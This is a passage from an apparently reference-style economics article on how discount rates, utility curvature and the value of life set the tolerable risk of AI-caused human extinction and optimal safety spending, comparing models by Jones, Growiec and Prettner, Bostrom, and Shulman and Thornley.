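| Remove the hazard for good | 50 | 67 |

The paradox holds for measures that remove a fixed amount of risk, because the future they protect is worth less when the risk is higher. But a higher risk also leaves more to remove, so the paradox fails for measures that eliminate the risk entirely. In Growiec and Prettner's model, where ρ is zero, permanently eliminating the risk would have infinite value.

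If the remedy is a research programme that will end the hazard only after many years, humanity may not survive long enough to benefit. With these numbers, the higher hazard raises the programme's value if it takes less than about 29 years and lowers it if it takes longer.

Growiec and Prettner allow an exception for people who believe a measure will lower the risk. These people could support the measure and lower their estimate of the risk at the same time. This exception is broad because most people who support a safety measure expect it to work. The paradox therefore applies mainly to small or slow measures, and to investments that don't affect extinction. For example, someone who came to expect a 1% yearly risk of extinction from AI would have less reason to spend money on flood defences for the next century.

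It also explains present neglect poorly. Growiec and Prettner say that governments behave as if the hazard were about zero. If the hazard were zero, the measures in the table would be worth nothing, because there would be no risk to remove. Acknowledging a hazard of 1% would raise the value of ending it from nothing to 50 years of welfare.

### Other dangers in the background

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad reaches a similar conclusion about the value of prevention without relying on impatience. He points out that people saved from one catastrophe may still die in another. Let r be the total risk of extinction per century, and b the part that comes from engineered diseases. Cutting b by 1% in this century alone adds 0.01b/r centuries to humanity's expected future. Cutting it by 1% in every century adds about 0.01b/r²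 centuries.

If b is 1% and r is 2%, the one-century cut adds half a year and the permanent cut adds 25 years. If r is 20% because other dangers are greater, the one-century cut adds about 18 days and the permanent cut adds about three months.

Thorstad applies this to an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie that spending $250 billion on biosecurity would cut the risk from disease by 1%. In one of their models, which ignores other dangers, the programme costs $18–50 for each year of life it saves. Adding a background risk of 20% a century raises the cost to $7,100–20,000. If the programme lowers the risk only in this century, the cost is $35,000–100,000. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

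People who campaign against extinction risk often emphasise how dangerous the world is. Thorstad's argument implies that this weakens their case for working on any one danger, unless they make a further assumption. He considers the "time of perils" hypothesis the most promising candidate, though he doubts it. It holds that risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, in which richer societies spend more on safety, is one attempt to justify the hypothesis.

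Whether extinction risk will fall after a "time of perils" can be decisive for a planner who sets ρ at zero, but it barely matters to one who uses a conventional market rate. Suppose the risk is 20% a century, or about 0.22% a year. With ρ at zero, humanity's expected future is about 450 years if the risk stays at that level, and about 780,000 years if it falls after 50 years to the natural limit of 1 in 870,000 a year. With ρ at 2%, a constant stream of welfare is worth 45 years of present welfare in the first case and 47 in the second.

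A background danger also makes the gamble on AI more attractive, and rightly so if the danger is real. In the running model with ρ at 1% and η at 2, adding a 1% yearly hazard from other causes raises the tolerable risk from 3.5% to 4.9%, because humanity has less of a future to lose and the faster growth arrives early enough for people to enjoy much of it. With Ord's 0.09% for dangers other than AI, it rises only to about 3.7%.

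## Setting the value of being alive

Besides ρ and η, extinction models need a third parameter, the level of utility, which sets how good a year of life is compared with being dead. Two economists who agree on ρ, η and the extinction hazard can still arrive at tolerable risks that differ by a factor of thousands if they choose different values for it. People arguing about ρ and η can overlook this parameter because climate economists rarely had to choose it.

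### Why climate models can do without it

Suppose a climate economist adds 100 units to everyone's utility in every year. If the same number of people live under every policy, each policy's total rises by the same amount and the ranking stays the same. The Ramsey rule doesn't change either, since it depends only on what one more dollar is worth. Economists therefore can't infer the level of utility from interest rates or savings rates.

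With extinction, the added units disappear along with the people. The tolerable risk in the running model is the gain from AI divided by the value of the future with AI. At the baseline values the gain is 16.7 years of today's consumption, whatever the value of a life-year, v. The future at stake does depend on v:

| v | Value of the future with AI, η = 2 | Tolerable risk, η = 2 | Tolerable risk, η = 1 |
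|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 191.7 | 8.7% | 50% |
| 6 | 341.7 | 4.9% | 36% |
| 12 | 641.7 | 2.6% | 24% |

A modeller who sets the utility of death to zero still has to say how far above zero life is. Jones calls the zero a free normalisation because only the gap between life and death matters. The textbook utility function, c^(1−η)/(1−η), is negative when η is above 1, so it rates life as worse than death unless the modeller adds a constant. Chen's paper on AI shares has the same problem.

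### How Jones gets v = 6

Jones starts from the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is what people pay for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one death avoided. If workers want an extra $1,000 to accept a one-in-10,000 chance of being killed, the VSL is $1,000 × 10,000 = $10 million. A 40-year-old with that VSL might live another 40 years, so each year is worth $250,000. Jones divides this by average annual consumption of $40,000 to get 6.25, or roughly 6. Whether a price for small personal risks suits the death of everyone is a separate question.

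Dividing the VSL by 40 treats every remaining year as equally valuable today. Someone who discounts their own later years at 2% would count those 40 years as 27.5, so each would be worth about $363,000 and v would be about 9. In the baseline, that would cut the tolerable risk from 4.9% to 3.4%. A planner who thinks people discount their own futures, but refuses on ethical grounds to discount other people's, could accept the higher v and still set ρ near zero.

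Jones then chooses the constant in the utility function so that v equals 6. With today's consumption set to 1, the constant, which is also the utility ceiling, is 7 when η is 2 and 6.5 when η is 3. A modeller who doesn't reset it for each η can get absurd results. For example, if consumption is in dollars, a constant of 0.000175 gives a v of 6 when η is 2, but keeping that constant and raising η to 3 makes a year of life worth 280,000 years of consumption.

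The value of 6 applies only to someone with average American consumption. When η is 2, Jones's formula gives v = 7c − 1, where c is consumption as a multiple of the average. Someone with half the average has a v of 2.5 and would tolerate a 10% risk in the running model, while someone with twice the average has a v of 13 and would tolerate 2.4%. Jones likewise concludes that people in poor countries would rationally gamble more because they have more to gain from growth.

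### Growiec and Prettner's subsistence level

Growiec and Prettner fix the level differently. Their utility function is

u(C) = (C^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η)

which is zero when C is 1. They interpret C as consumption divided by the minimum a person needs to survive. Anyone who falls below that minimum dies, so utility at the minimum should equal the utility of death, which they also set to zero. They add that dividing by a minimum keeps the results from depending on the units of measurement.

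This choice leaves no separate number for the value of life. To find the v it implies, divide the utility of a year by the utility of one more unit of consumption, which is C^(−η), and then by consumption itself:

v = (C^(η−1) − 1)/(η − 1)

When η is 1, this becomes v = ln C. The value of life now depends on η and on how far today's consumption is above the minimum. Growiec and Prettner describe their starting point only as "today's consumption level", but their published results reveal the number. For η = 1, ρ = 3% and growth of 30% with AI and 1.75% without it, they report a tolerable risk of immediate extinction of 0.453642. Solving the running model's formula for v gives

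v = (0.2825/0.453642 − 0.30)/0.03 = 10.758

and e^10.758 is about 47,000.

The same starting value reproduces their result for η = 2. Utility then has a ceiling of 47,000 in units of today's consumption, and living at the ceiling forever is worth 47,000/0.03, or about 1,566,667 years of consumption. The shortfall while utility rises toward the ceiling is 21.1 without AI and 3.0 with it, so AI adds 18.0. Dividing 18.0 by the value of the future gives 0.0000115, the figure they report. Readers could check the starting value directly in the replication files that Growiec and Prettner posted in May 2026.

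A v of about 11 at η = 1 is unremarkable, since a VSL of $10 million implies almost the same figure if people discount their own later years at 3%. But v rises to 432 when η is 1.5 and to 47,000 when η is 2. At Jones's consumption figure of $40,000, these values would make a single year of life worth $17 million and $1.9 billion.

Nobody behaves as if life were worth that much. With η at 2 and v at 47,000, unlimited wealth for the rest of a person's life would raise their utility by about 0.002%, so they would turn it down if it came with a 0.01% chance of immediate death. A worker with a VSL of $10 million accepts that same risk for $1,000.

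### How much of the effect comes from curvature

The next table compares Growiec and Prettner's results with the results for the same ρ and growth rates when v stays at 6. The last column is this reference's own calculation.

| η | v implied by a starting consumption of 47,000 | Tolerable risk, Growiec and Prettner | Tolerable risk with v = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 432 | 0.28% | 16% |
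| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 7.8% |

In Growiec and Prettner's results, raising risk aversion, η, from 1 to 2 cuts the tolerable risk by a factor of about 39,000. With the value of life, v, fixed at 6, the same change cuts it by a factor of 7.5. Risk aversion still matters a great deal, but most of its apparent effect comes from the value of life rising with it. Growiec and Prettner conclude that their findings are extremely sensitive to risk aversion, but this extreme sensitivity depends on letting the value of life rise too.

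The 0.28% appears in the paper's results table as a probability of 0.0028. The text beside the table misprints it as "0.0028%", which is a hundred times too small, but the later discussion gives the correct figure, as does the formula above.

The level of utility also affects their conclusion that a planner with realistic risk aversion would avoid transformative AI unless it was almost completely safe. They quote forecasts of 3% on Metaculus (for extinction or near-extinction from AI by 2100), about 10% from Ord, and 10–25% from Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who run AI companies. A planner with a cutoff of 0.28% would reject AI on all of these forecasts, but with a cutoff of 16%, the same planner would adopt it on Metaculus's or Ord's, provided that growth reached 30%.

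The level of v also matters when AI is certain to kill everyone on a known date. With ρ at 3%, η at 1.5 and 30% growth, Growiec and Prettner's planner accepts such an AI only if that date is at least 196 years away. With v at 6, the minimum would fall to 63 years.

Their argument for spending more on safety depends much less on the level of v. With η = 1, they find that a planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. With v at 6, the figure falls to 80%. When consumption grows by 30% a year, losing 80% of it sets people back by only a little over five years.

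### Where life stops being better than death

It is reasonable to put zero utility at the edge of survival, but Growiec and Prettner's threshold seems far too low. Their starting value for consumption, 47,000, is close to American consumption per person in dollars. It is probably in dollars, which would put the survival threshold at one dollar a year. Because consumption isn't divided by a realistic minimum, the results depend on the units. With η at 2, measuring consumption in thousands of dollars would raise the tolerable risk from 0.001% to 1.15%.

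A more realistic threshold might be $400 a year, a little over a dollar a day. Average American consumption is 100 times that, so v would be 18 when η is 1.5 and 99 when η is 2. The tolerable risks would then be 6.2% and 0.54%, below the figures for v = 6 but far above the published ones.

Jones's method has the opposite problem. Holding v at 6 for an average American means that life is no better than death at a high level of consumption, about $5,700 a year (a seventh of the average) when η is 2 and about $11,100 when η is 3. Billions of people live on less than $5,700 a year, and the formula would count their deaths as a gain. Jones notes a related objection from the economist Sherwin Rosen, that a year of life should never be worth less than the year's consumption, because anyone would give up their consumption to be alive to consume. When η is 2, the formula violates this condition for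 anyone consuming less than about $11,400.

With a single η, a $400 threshold is compatible with a v of 6 at $40,000 only if η is about 1.11. The tolerable risk is then 39%, assuming ρ is 3% and AI growth is 30%. A modeller who started with an η of 2 might reasonably see this as a reason to give up the single η rather than accept that much risk.

Utility need not have the same curvature for the very poor as for people richer than anyone alive today. A modeller could use an η of 1.11 below today's average consumption and 2 above it, which would make life better than death for everyone consuming more than $400 a year and keep v at 6. The tolerable risk would again be 7.8%, because everyone in the running model starts at today's average and only gets richer. The awkward zero point in Jones's formula therefore doesn't distort the results of this model, but it would distort those of a model that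 included the world's poor.

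## Using the preferences of people alive today

An economist can try to avoid the dispute over future generations by counting only people alive today. These people show how much they value their own survival when they buy safer cars or demand higher pay for dangerous work. A government that uses only these valuations doesn't have to decide how much the welfare of somebody born in 2150 matters.

In a 2025 paper, Jones uses the preferences of people alive today to ask what share of GDP a self-interested public should spend on making AI safer.

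### How Jones gets 15.8% of GDP

In the model, society has ten years to prepare for a single moment of danger. Each year it gives up a share x of its income for safety and consumes the rest. At the end of the ten years, everyone either dies or lives out a normal life. The best x maximizes

u(1 − x) + (1 − p(x)) × β × V

Here p(x) is the probability of extinction after spending x, V is the value of the life people would still have ahead of them, and β discounts that value over the ten years. With Jones's baseline numbers,

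p(x) = 1% × (0.5 + 0.5 × e^(−6.93x))

The risk is 1% if nobody spends anything, and half of that risk would remain no matter how much was spent. Spending 10% of GDP a year for ten years, or one year's GDP in total, would halve the rest.

A value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million is about 180 years of average American consumption, which Jones now puts at $56,000 a year. A 40-year-old with 40 years left to live will have only 30 left if the danger comes in ten years, so Jones reduces the 180 to 135. Discounting at 1% a year over those ten years lowers the figure to 122.

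At these values, the first dollar of safety spending buys about $4.20 worth of expected survival. Further dollars remove less risk, and people miss them more because they have already given up part of their income. The two sides balance at 15.8% of GDP a year, by which point the risk has fallen from 1% to 0.67%. For the United States that is roughly $4.9 trillion a year. Jones also reports how the answer moves when he changes one input at a time:

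| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| VSL of $5 million | 8.3% |
| VSL of $15 million | 20.2% |
| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |

The best amount to spend is zero if the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of survival. That happens if the risk is 0.1%, or if safety work is one-fifth as effective as in the baseline.

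Jones's 10 million simulations draw the risk evenly from 0 to 2%, the share of it that can be removed from 0 to 100%, and the other uncertain inputs from similarly wide ranges. The best level of spending averages 8.1% of GDP. It is zero in 33% of the runs and at least 1% of GDP in 65%. When the range for the risk extends to 10%, the average rises to 20.7% and the share of runs with no spending falls to 13%. In an interview with Dave Gilson (2026), Jones said he couldn't give the right figure but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

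These results depend heavily on how much spending reduces the risk, and nobody has good data on that. Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, suggests that a planner who distrusts all the probabilities might prepare for the worst plausible case. This favors spending more if the only doubt concerns the size of the risk. But if the plausible cases include one in which the risk is high and money does nothing to reduce it, that is the worst case at every level of spending, so the planner spends nothing.

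Lashkari also questions whether safety spending and the pace of AI can be chosen separately, since most proposals for reducing the risk would affect how companies develop AI. Reducing the risk would then mean delaying growth as well as spending money.

### Why ρ and η hardly matter here

The value of a statistical life (VSL) already includes people's own discounting, so ρ applies only to the ten years before the danger. Discounting over that period leaves 86% of the original value at a rate of 1.5% and 99% at 0.1%. In the running model, lowering ρ from 1.5% to 0.1% makes the future about fifteen times as valuable.

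The curvature of utility, η, has little effect either, because the VSL sets the value of survival directly. Solving Jones's equation with η at 1 instead of 2 gives spending of 18.0% of GDP, and with η at 3 it gives 14.2%. Here η only measures how much people mind giving up a large part of their income, and isn't used to value the consumption of people 148 times richer than anyone today.

Discounting becomes important again once the planner counts people not yet born. In one variant, Jones adds one future generation the size of the present one and values each of its lives at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old. This raises optimal spending from 15.8% to 29.5%. He calls this a limited degree of altruism, but doesn't explain why it should stop at one generation.

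A planner could instead count everyone who would ever be born, discounting later births at ρ. If the population is constant and people live for 80 years, births each year equal one-eightieth of the population, and their discounted total is 1/(80ρ) generations. This total equals Jones's single generation when ρ is 1.25%. The next table shows the results of his equation for other values of ρ.

| ρ | Best spending, living people only | Best spending, counting all later births |
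|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11.5% | 17% |
| 1.5% | 15.3% | 28% |
| 1% | 15.8% | 31% |
| 0.1% | 16.8% | 52% |

Stern's ρ and Nordhaus's 2007 ρ give nearly the same result in the middle column, but their results in the last column differ by 24 percentage points. Jones's base case gives future people no weight, which avoids the dispute but is also an ethical judgment, and a more extreme one than Nordhaus's.

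Evidence from living people also creates a problem for η. Lashkari points out that the VSL rises with income at a rate that depends on curvature. Under the formula, a 1% rise in income should raise the VSL by η + 1/v percent. Studies find an increase of 0.5–1%. With v at 6, this implies an η between about 0.3 and 0.8.

The η these studies point to is far below the 2 that Jones uses. With an η of 2, someone with twice the average income should pay more than four times as much for safety, but the studies suggest at most twice as much. A lower η makes little difference in the spending model, but in the running model, an η of 0.8 and a ρ of 2% imply that society should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for 10% growth. An economist who takes v from what people pay for safety but ignores how those payments vary with income leaves out evidence about η.

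### What governments pay to prevent extinction

Scaling the VSL from small personal risks to larger ones can give impossible answers. At $10 million a life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000, or 1.8 years of average consumption, which is more than anyone could give up in a single year. With η at 2, a person paying out of one year's consumption would give up 64% of it. Jones's model handles this part of the problem by spreading the payments over ten years and making each successive dollar harder to give up.

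It doesn't address the other difference, that extinction would kill everyone at once. In *Existential AI risk*, a comment on Jones's paper, the Yale economist Judith Chevalier (2025) looks at what governments spend on a danger of that kind, asteroids.

Chevalier puts the yearly chance of an asteroid devastating the United States at 2.4 in a million. She guesses that American efforts since 2015, including a 2022 mission that changed the path of a harmless asteroid, have halved it. Over ten years, that lowers the risk by 12 in a million and saves, in expectation, about 4,100 of 340 million American lives. The programme cost at most about $3 billion, so the government paid roughly $0.75 million per life. Jones's comparable figure is $7.5 million, because he counts only the 30 years of life that would remain after the ten-year wait.

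At Chevalier's figure, the first dollar of AI safety spending in Jones's baseline would buy only 42 cents' worth of survival, so the best amount to spend would be zero. The risk from AI would have to be 10% instead of 1% for the best amount to return to 15.8% of GDP.

The $0.75 million figure is rough. About 40% of the risk included in the calculation comes from smaller asteroids that could destroy a city, but the calculation treats such a strike as killing the whole population. Excluding these asteroids raises the figure to about $1.2 million. Counting protection beyond the first ten years would lower it.

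A low price per life also doesn't prove that the buyer puts a low value on life. A family that pays $20 for a smoke alarm might have been willing to pay $1,000. To infer a value from spending, an economist has to know what the next dollar would have achieved. Chevalier assumes it would have achieved as much as earlier dollars did, but acknowledges that the implied value would be higher if each extra dollar achieved less than the one before. She still thinks spending is probably low by the usual standards.

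Chevalier offers three explanations. One is that people really do regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths. Public opinion offers little support for this. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey that she cites, 60% of American adults thought asteroid monitoring should be a top priority for NASA, and only 9% thought NASA shouldn't do it.

People may also be bad at judging tiny probabilities, and so fail to press politicians for more money. This explanation seems more likely, and Chevalier expects the problem to be worse for AI, where even experts disagree about the probability. If she is right, the asteroid budget is weak evidence of what people want. The VSL could be unreliable for the same reason, although a roofer who has seen colleagues fall probably understands the risk of roofing better than a voter understands the risk of an asteroid.

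Her remaining explanation is that each country leaves the cost to others, which fits the fact that most governments spend almost nothing on asteroid defence. It explains US spending less well, because the $0.75 million figure counts only American lives, and by Jones's standard saving those lives alone would have justified expanding the programme. Countries could be more tempted to leave the cost of AI safety to others, because they can also profit from building AI faster.

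Wages and asteroid budgets are both evidence of how people behave, but the estimates drawn from them differ by a factor of ten. An economist describing the public's preferences has to choose between them, partly by judging which behaviour is a mistake. Wages are probably the better guide to what people want for themselves, though asteroid budgets may better predict what their governments will do.

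### A cheaper programme on the same base

Shulman and Thornley (2024), in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, also argue for more spending without relying on the interests of future generations. They consider a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, such as developing prototype vaccines, monitoring waste water for new pathogens and funding research on AI safety. They estimate that the package would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade and cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.

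That reduction would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then discount at 7% a year, the highest rate that American regulators use, as if all the benefits arrived at the end of the decade. This leaves $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans already alive. At $11.8 million per life, with a discount rate of 3% and a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which they consider more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

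The discount rate matters little here too. Even with the cautious numbers, the package passes a cost-benefit test at any discount rate up to about 12%. The estimate that it would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points matters much more, and that estimate is a judgment. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine many worlds like ours and consider whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them.

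Shulman and Thornley's $40 billion a year is about 0.13% of American GDP, less than a hundredth of Jones's 15.8%. Yet they are more optimistic about what the money can do. In Jones's baseline, $400 billion would cut the risk by about 0.0045 percentage points, less than a twentieth of the reduction they assume. Shulman and Thornley cost a list of measures, while Jones looks for the point at which society should stop spending, so the two proposals are not direct rivals. But the gap between their assumptions about how much spending reduces risk is far larger than any effect of ρ on either calculation.

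### When AI could lengthen lives

Both of these calculations concern safety spending, with little at stake beyond the next few decades. In his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom counts only living people but asks whether and when to build the technology. Discounting matters a great deal in his models.

He starts with an average person who has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence led to cures for ageing, so that people of every age died at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If p is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it immediately instead of never increases expected years of life when (1 − p) × 1,400 is more than 40. The tolerable risk is therefore about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the tolerable risk would be about 33%.

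Most of those 1,400 years are a long way off. If people discount their later years at ρ, Bostrom's equations give a tolerable risk of

p* = 1 − (1/1,400 + ρ)/(1/40 + ρ)

| ρ | Tolerable risk | If life after AI is also twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 93% | 97% |
| 1.5% | 61% | 80% |
| 3% | 44% | 72% |
| 5% | 32% | 66% |

Impatience makes the planner more cautious here, because it reduces the value of the potential gain more than the value of the 40 years at risk. In the running model with η at 2, impatience makes the planner less cautious, because the distant future is mostly something the planner could lose.

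The ethical case against discounting is weaker here because a person who gives less weight to their own life at 300 isn't neglecting someone else. Evidence about how people discount their own futures is therefore more relevant than it was to the dispute between Stern and Nordhaus, but the estimates vary enormously. At a discount rate of 33% a year, the average from laboratory and field experiments, the tolerable risk would be only 7%.

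Discounting also affects how long to wait for safer technology. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and safety research reduces it by 1% of its current level each year. Bostrom finds that launching at once is best for people alive today if there is no discounting, while a 29-year delay is best at a 3% discount rate. If research reduces the risk by 10% a year, the best delays are much closer together, at 9.4 years with no discounting and 11.3 years at 3%.

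If life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer, discounting can instead favour an earlier launch, since impatient people don't want to wait for the improvement. Bostrom also assumes diminishing returns to years of life, so that an extra decade is worth less to someone who already expects to live for centuries. With the parameter value he takes from health economics, this lengthens most delays only slightly.

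Bostrom's most practical result assumes that safety research speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study. In many of these cases, the best plan is to reach that stage quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using the system widely. Bostrom stresses that this is not a policy recommendation, partly because a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

The 97% figure has struck many readers as absurd. Bostrom notes that the probability in his model could also stand for the share of the population that dies. Critics replied that the model would then favour killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. The arithmetic does favour this, since it gives an average of 42 years of life per person instead of 40. The critics object to adding up years of life without regard to who gets them, and no value of ρ answers that objection.

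### Who counts, and for how much

People alive today have different interests, partly because someone with ten years to live, whether because of age or serious illness, has less to lose from a gamble on superintelligence than someone with sixty. In Bostrom's go-or-never model, this difference matters little without discounting, since the first person would accept a catastrophe risk of up to 99% and the second up to 96%. At a 3% discount rate, these limits fall to 76% and 34%. If the real risk were 50%, the first person would then want superintelligence launched now and the second would want it never launched, but society can make only one choice for both.

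Many older people would also think of their grandchildren. Bostrom replies that the young care about their parents and grandparents too, so these ties may roughly cancel. Older people also don't treat the time they have left as expendable. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. However, the patients were trading length of life for quality, not taking a risk with either.

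Jones avoids the conflict by using a single 40-year-old to represent everyone. That simplification is reasonable for a budget, where people mostly disagree about how much to pay, but it would hide a great deal in a decision about whether to take the gamble at all.

None of these methods counts future people's own preferences. Shulman and Thornley reply that a democratic government needs the support of living voters. They argue that a policy based on the overwhelming value of future generations could require extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would reject it. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would already justify funding the most effective measures, so they expect that following it would reduce extinction risk by almost as much as the more demanding policy would.

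Future generations could still count if living people are willing to pay to protect them. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year for humanity's long-term survival, Shulman and Thornley would have the government add that $1.65 billion to its budget and spend it on, for example, refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilization. This may be as much as a democracy can do, but it measures how much living people care about their descendants, which can differ from how much those descendants' welfare matters, and it implies that a generation has no obligation to descendants it doesn't care about.

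Leaving out future people is a cautious assumption in a safety budget, because including them could only increase the spending, but it can be a reckless one in a decision about building AI. Bostrom's 97% comes from comparing a much longer life with one that will end soon anyway, but humanity as a whole isn't due to die in 40 years. Binder (2021) similarly concludes in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* that people who care only about their own survival should accept riskier gambles than humanity should.

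### Asking people directly

A survey could ask people directly for p*, the largest chance of human extinction they would accept in return for specified benefits from AI. This would not require separate estimates of ρ, η or v.

Polls about worry don't measure how much risk of extinction people would accept in exchange for a cure for cancer or a doubled income. In 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race, and 19% said very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. A very concerned person might believe that the danger is large, or might believe that it is small but still be unwilling to accept it.

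Even a well-designed survey question might not reveal a settled preference. Shulman and Thornley describe experiments that asked whether human extinction would be uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that left a few survivors. Only 23% of respondents thought so at first. The figure was 50% when the researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. A survey of acceptable AI risk would have to describe the future that AI might bring, and that description could change the answer as much as the choice between Stern's ρ and Nordhaus's does.

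## How far the conclusions change

In the running model, a planner with Stern's parameters would accept a 75% chance of human extinction in return for 10% growth. A planner with the parameters Nordhaus used in 2007 would accept only a 4.3% chance. Stern wanted far more urgent action on climate change than Nordhaus did, yet his parameters lead to a much more reckless policy on AI. Swapping their values of ρ helps show why.

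| ρ | η | Welfare without AI | Welfare with AI | Gain from AI | Tolerable risk p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (Stern) | 1 (Stern) | 26,000 | 106,000 | 80,000 | 75% |
| 1.5% (Nordhaus) | 2 (Nordhaus) | 438 | 458 | 19.9 | 4.3% |
| 0.1% (Stern) | 2 (Nordhaus) | 6,952 | 6,990 | 37.7 | 0.54% |
| 1.5% (Nordhaus) | 1 (Stern) | 489 | 844 | 356 | 42% |

This reference's own calculations set v at 6 and assume growth of 2% without AI and 10% with it. Welfare is measured in years of today's average consumption. With Stern's values of ρ and η, the formula for η = 1 gives 0.08/(6 × 0.001 + 0.10) = 75%. Using Nordhaus's ρ instead gives 0.08/(6 × 0.015 + 0.10) = 42%. When ρ is 0.1% and η is 2, living at the utility ceiling forever is worth 7/0.001 = 7,000. The time spent below that ceiling reduces welfare by 1/0.021 = 47.6 without AI and 1/0.101 = 9.9 with it. AI therefore adds 37.7, which is 0.54%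 of the 6,990 total with AI.

A single formula covers these cases and every η in between:

p* = ρ(gA − g0) / {[ρ + (η − 1)g0] × [vρ + v(η − 1)gA + gA]}

Cutting ρ from 1.5% to 0.1% reduces the risk the planner accepts to an eighth if η is 2, but nearly doubles it if η is 1. Because the effect of each parameter depends on the other, nobody can divide the gap between 75% and 4.3% into a part due to ρ and a part due to η.

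Ord writes that disagreements about trading economic benefits against existential risk almost always come from ρ. Jones's paper surprised him because the larger disagreement in its model is about η. It was reasonable to expect ρ to matter more. Ord points out that at a ρ of 1%, damage that begins in 500 years and lasts a billion years matters less than a single year of the same damage today.

### Why the order reverses from climate policy

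In climate policy, a low ρ and a low η both favour action, because each gives more weight to a dollar lost by richer people in the future.

With AI, the extra dollars for rich people are instead what the planner gains by taking the risk, so a low η favours the gamble. A low ρ increases the value of both the gain and the future at stake, so its effect on the tolerable risk depends on which increases more.

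In any given year, some share of people's utility would come from AI. The tolerable risk is the average of that share over all future years, weighted by each year's discounted utility.

| Years from now | Share of utility due to AI, η = 1 | Share of utility due to AI, η = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 6.8% |
| 20 | 20% | 7.8% |
| 50 | 36% | 5.2% |
| 200 | 62% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 75% | almost none |

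Lowering ρ gives more weight to later years, which makes the planner bolder when η is 1 and more cautious when η is 2. When η is 1, utility has no upper limit, the gap between the two growth paths widens forever, and AI accounts for more of what people have in later years. When η is 2, utility has a ceiling that people approach with or without AI. AI's contribution peaks after about 20 years and then fades until it hardly matters, while extinction would still remove about seven units of utility every year.

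In the η = 2 column, the tolerable risk is at most 5.7%, which it reaches when ρ is 4.8%. If growth is all AI offers, someone who accepts an η of 2 and thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone should therefore refuse it, whatever value of ρ they choose.

### Stern's 75% is fragile

A small increase in η removes most of Stern's tolerance for risk. With ρ at 0.1%, raising η from 1 to 1.1 cuts the tolerable risk from 75% to 16%, and raising it to 1.5 cuts it to 1.8%. The two values of ρ give the same tolerable risk, 36%, when η is about 1.04. Above that, the planner with Stern's ρ tolerates less risk than the other planner.

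The 75% figure also requires 10% growth to continue for an implausibly long time. At a ρ of 0.1%, half the weight on future years falls more than 690 years ahead, when people would be consuming about 10³⁰ times as much as they do now. If AI instead brings 10% growth for 50 years and growth then returns to 2%, the tolerable risk at η = 1 falls to 13% with Stern's ρ and 28% with Nordhaus's. The more patient planner therefore tolerates less risk even at η = 1. The figures for η = 2 barely change, because most of the benefit already came within the first 50 years.

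A defender of Stern does not have to defend a 75% gamble, because the ethical case for a near-zero ρ does not support an η of 1. Stern used an η of 1 to value climate damage to people several times richer than we are. Applying it to people 148 times richer, after 50 years of rapid growth, is a separate judgment. Under the prescriptive method, a planner can revise a parameter if its consequences turn out to be unacceptable. A planner who keeps Stern's ρ but chooses an η of 2 is the most cautious of the four compared.

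Nordhaus's side is no more fixed. With the η of 0.95 from DICE-2023 and the effective ρ of 2.6%, which includes the risk premium, the tolerable risk is 37%, more than eight times the figure for his 2007 parameters. (If a modeller leaves out the premium and uses a ρ of 0.1%, welfare is infinite with and without AI, and the model cannot rank them.)

Even parameters from the same survey can give very different tolerable risks. In the survey by Drupp and colleagues, the median responses (ρ = 0.5%, η = 1) give a tolerable risk of 62%, while the mean responses (ρ = 1.1%, η = 1.35) give 13%.

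### The same pattern in published results

Jones varied the curvature parameter η with ρ fixed at 2%. His cutoffs for 10% growth are 35% when η is 1.01, 4.9% when it is 2 and 1.9% when it is 3. He also considered a "singularity" in which consumption becomes infinite on the first day, which gives cutoffs of 93%, 7.1% and 2.6% for the same values of η.

The timing of the gain also matters in the singularity results. When Jones lowers ρ to 0.55%, the 93% cutoff falls to 91%, although η is almost 1. Everyone receives the full benefit immediately, so a patient planner expects no larger gains later. But the economy without AI keeps growing, and a patient planner gives that growth more weight.

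Growiec and Prettner varied ρ as well as η. The table shows their results for AI that raises growth to 30%. The last two columns give the earliest extinction date the planner would accept if the AI were certain to kill everyone on a known date.

| ρ | Immediate risk, η = 1 | Immediate risk, η = 1.5 | Certain extinction, η = 1 | Certain extinction, η = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 0.28% | 30 years | 118 years |
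| 3% | 45% | 0.28% | 42 years | 196 years |
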